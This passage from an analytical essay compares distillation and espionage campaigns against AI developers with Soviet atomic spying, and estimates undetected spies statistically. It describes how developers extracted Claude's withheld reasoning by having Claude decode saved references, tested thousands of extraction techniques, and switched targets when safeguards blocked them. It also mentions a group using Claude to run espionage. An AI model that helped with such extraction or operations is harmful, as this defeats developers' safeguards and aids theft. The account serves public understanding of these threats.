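|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
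| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Ranking the labs by their totals is misleading because the totals cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high.

Many of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, because these steps are especially useful for training. Anthropic normally withholds the full text and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting the reasoning, then used the successful techniques on a larger scale.

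Anthropic identified the developers partly from metadata, the technical details attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, these matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. These clues are more specific than those behind many Venona identifications. But outsiders cannot examine Anthropic's logs, just as historians cannot check the translators' readings against the Russian texts.

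The requests are also direct evidence of what the developers wanted. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's first campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. By comparison, the KGB took sixteen months to get from its first detailed questions about the bomb to a plan for its officers. The developers' choice of target also depended on what they could access. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

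### The September 2026 accusation and the Chinese reply

The US government had been making similar accusations since the spring. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of Chinese campaigns that could produce models that appear equivalent at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

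The most detailed accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had copied from American models since at least late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They considered it likely that the Chinese government was aware of this, but did not claim that it had ordered the campaigns.

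Some of the advisory's dates cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several periods, since DeepSeek kept updating V3. The error does not undermine the accusation as a whole, but it makes the advisory a poor source for when DeepSeek began copying a particular model.

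The advisory may also not be independent of the companies' reports. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). If the agencies relied on the companies' logs, the advisory and the reports are partly the same evidence. Of the advisory and Anthropic's September report, one names six developers and the other seven, with five in both and eight in total. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 6 × 7 / 5, or about eight, which suggests that almost none are missing. As with the Soviet lists, shared information makes this estimate a minimum.

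China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral, common technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of protecting a monopoly and threatened countermeasures. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the foreign ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies and that no company was known to have rebutted them.

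The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies also call it legitimate and useful. The disagreement is about the alleged use of false identities, stolen payment cards and borrowed credentials, which a general defense of distillation does not address. The absence of a rebuttal does not prove the charge either, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to say nothing.

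There is also some evidence of Chinese demand. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army widely use distillation. According to an account republished by MyJoyOnline, they use the output of powerful models to build small, specialized ones that can run on local computers. These papers are the nearest public counterpart to Igor Kurchatov's secret assessments of the material he received.

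### Stolen weights and recruited staff

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model itself on suitable computers, study it and try to remove its safeguards. Such a theft normally requires a break-in or an insider. Distillation requires only user accounts, but it produces only an imitation of the abilities the distiller asked about.

A recruited employee can provide other information, such as the methods behind the next model or which experiments failed. Ding's files were broadly of this kind, since they described how Google builds and runs its training systems. An employee might also help outsiders access the model weights.

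Heavy distillation is weak evidence that a government is recruiting staff or trying to steal weights, because a company has commercial reasons to copy a competitor's product and can do so without spies. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, but it does not offer them to the general public. Somebody who wanted to copy Mythos would probably have to break in or find an insider, and neither would show up as suspicious customer traffic.

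In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights. Level 3 should stop criminal groups but not capable government hackers. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Another account of the same story, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both companies below level 3.

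Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in August the company itself had described sophisticated insiders, and government attackers using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. These reviews assess vulnerability and don't show whether anyone has attacked. They make the lack of reported attacks less reassuring, though, because a company that cannot keep out a skilled intruder may also fail to notice one.

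Press reports describe some more traditional spying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a *Financial Times* investigation, mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. The bug alone does not show which government, if any, planted it. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. This hiring shows how seriously the companies take the threat, but not how large the threat is.

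Anthropic was more specific in its filing with the US securities regulator, telling investors that people using false identities had already sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, but Anthropic was reporting something that had happened. The disclosure leaves open whether the applicants wanted secrets, a salary or access they could sell.

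### Which kinds of evidence the public has

The evidence about Soviet atomic espionage became public over more than sixty years. The table matches each kind with its nearest present counterpart:

| Evidence on Soviet espionage | Nearest counterpart for AI developers | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted cables | Intelligence intercepts; developers' logs of attackers' requests | Selected summaries of logs, no intercepted orders |
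| Vassiliev notebooks | Internal files of a foreign intelligence service | Nothing |
| Soviet government documents | Foreign government plans and scientists' requests | Published papers and patents |
| Officers' memoirs | Recollections of those who ran the operations | Nothing comparable |
| Army, FBI and MI5 files | Companies' internal investigations; counterintelligence files | Fragments in court papers and the press |
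| Trials and confessions | The Ding case and other prosecutions | Charges, verdicts and rulings |
| Canadian white paper of 1946 | The September 2026 advisory | The full document, but not the evidence behind it |

A member of the public in 2026 is therefore in roughly the position of a newspaper reader around 1950, who knew of a few trials and official warnings. That reader would have heard of Klaus Fuchs and David Greenglass but not Theodore Hall, and could not have reliably told when Moscow had given its orders.

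The logs are the only kind of evidence without a good precedent. Like the cables, they record actions as they happened, and the attackers did not mean them to be read. Some attackers even do their work with the targeted lab's own product. Anthropic watched a group use Claude to plan and run operations against more than 20 organizations, activity it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic could see the operators' targets, but that is not the same as seeing the instructions from whoever employed them.

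### How much silence is worth

Chhabria's ruling threw out the espionage convictions in the best-known case of theft at an AI developer. If the public now knows of no government agent inside one of these companies, how much should that lower estimates of how many there are?

Let n be the number of hidden sources and p the chance that any one of them becomes public in time to matter. If the exposures are independent, the probability that none becomes public in time is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, this is 81 percent for two sources and 35 percent for ten. An absence of exposures is only about 2.3 times as likely with two sources as with ten. Someone who initially thought two and ten sources equally likely should now assign 70 percent to two and 30 percent to ten.

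The value of p matters a great deal. The ten atomic sources whose detection times are known suggest several possible values:

| Historical measure | p | No source known, if there are two | No source known, if there are ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public by the end of 1945 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Public within five years of starting | 0.1 | 81% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Identified by investigators by the end of 1945 | 0.2 | 64% | 11% | 6 |
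| Public by the end of 1950 | 0.4 | 36% | 0.6% | 60 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to an outsider judging events of the last few years, and in both, silence is almost useless as evidence of the number of sources. Investigators with access to secret files are closer to the third row, so their silence would mean more, provided they reported everything they found.

Ten people are too few to estimate p precisely. If investigators identified two of the ten by 1945, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 3 to 56 percent. Over that range, the ratio varies from 1.2 to more than 600. Any spies still undiscovered would make the true p lower.

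The assumption that each source is discovered independently is also doubtful, as the chain of arrests from Fuchs to Greenglass shows. If ten sources worked in two networks, and exposing one member exposed the whole network, there would be only two independent chances of discovery. With p = 0.1 for each network, the probability that neither would be discovered is 81 percent.

Counting Ding as a known source would also reverse the result. The probability that exactly one source is known is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). With p = 0.1, that is 18 percent for two sources and 39 percent for ten, so the evidence would favor ten by about 2.2 to one, which is as weak as the evidence for few sources was without him. Whether he belongs in the count is disputed. The calculation cannot settle it, and the court found insufficient evidence that he intended to help the Chinese government.

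### Silence and a rise in reports

A lack of known sources is not evidence of successful spying, because whatever the value of p, it is at least as likely when there are few sources as when there are many. At p = 0.1, it is about 2.9 times as likely if there are no sources as if there are ten. Anyone who believes that AI developers have many undetected spies needs some other reason, such as the value of the developers' secrets or the weakness of their defenses.

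A rise in reports can mislead in the opposite way, by making better detection look like more copying. The totals Anthropic published grew from about 16.5 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September. If the real traffic was the same in both reporting periods, Anthropic missed more than nine-tenths of it the first time. It could have missed that much, since the February announcement did not mention Alibaba, by far the largest offender in September, though the American agencies date Alibaba's copying of Claude to late 2025. Anthropic had also improved its detection during the year.

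Better detection is a less convincing explanation for the increases among developers that were already being watched. DeepSeek's figure rose about eighty-fold, although the period covered by the February total is not stated. Some of the growth is probably real, but the published numbers do not show how much. The same problem affects the decrypted New York cables of 1943 and 1944, whose number doubled while the station was sending slightly fewer telegrams.

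New security staff will have a similar effect. A company that starts checking applicants more carefully will find more false identities even if the number of impostors stays the same. Prosecutors who make AI theft a priority will bring more cases.

### Where the comparison fails

Atomic spies had to carry papers out or memorize them. An intruder can now copy files from another continent, so an attacker may not need a human source. The model of n people, each with a chance of exposure, fits recruitment reasonably well but does not fit a break-in. One theft of weights could matter more than occasional documents from several employees, and the company might never learn who did it.

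Computers also keep records that the Manhattan Project lacked. A log of who opened which file can shorten detection from years to hours if someone reviews it. Google found evidence of Ding's thefts only after it learned of his outside ties. The 19-month lag is still short by the standards of the 1940s, but Ding was caught and the judge called his methods feeble, so a trained agent might go undetected for much longer.

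There are also more targets today. The Manhattan Project was a single government program, with Army security officers who could transfer a suspect to the Arctic. AI research is spread across many private companies that compete for the same employees, each with its own security rules and reasons to publicize or hide an incident. Five companies reporting one case each may therefore look safer than one company reporting five, though the total is the same.

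Open publication makes it especially hard to infer theft from a competitor's progress. Soviet scientists needed agents to get information that nobody would publish. Today a developer can read thousands of papers, hire experienced people legally and download capable open-weight models. A Chinese company that catches up may have copied a competitor's work, made its own advances or learned from published research. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend in significant part on distillation, but Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and so has an interest in that conclusion.

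### Evidence that would be informative

The public would learn more about a government's priorities from one dated instruction than from another hundred million intercepted exchanges. Such an instruction might come out through an indictment that quotes an intelligence officer's questions to an employee, or through a defector with documents. Prosecutors offered the jury more than 100 Google documents in the Ding case, but a single request from an official could have mattered more on the espionage counts. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service had moved AI specialists into its collection work would also help show its priorities, as the KGB's plan of August 1943 did for the bomb.

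Companies could make their figures much more useful by publishing how thoroughly they searched. For example, a count of false applicants means little without the number of applications screened and the screening method. If a company kept using an old detection method alongside each new one, readers could separate growth in attacks from improvements in detection. Two companies could also search their logs separately and compare results only afterwards, which would avoid the circularity in the present lists.

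The most direct improvement would be to measure p instead of borrowing it from the 1940s. A company could have trusted staff imitate thefts, without warning its security team, and record how many the team caught within three months. If it caught 45 out of 50, p would be about 0.9 for thefts of that kind. The chance of missing two real thefts would then be about 1 percent, so detecting none would be strong evidence against such thefts. The result would apply only to the methods the company had tested, and a government using a new method could still have a much better chance of going undetected.
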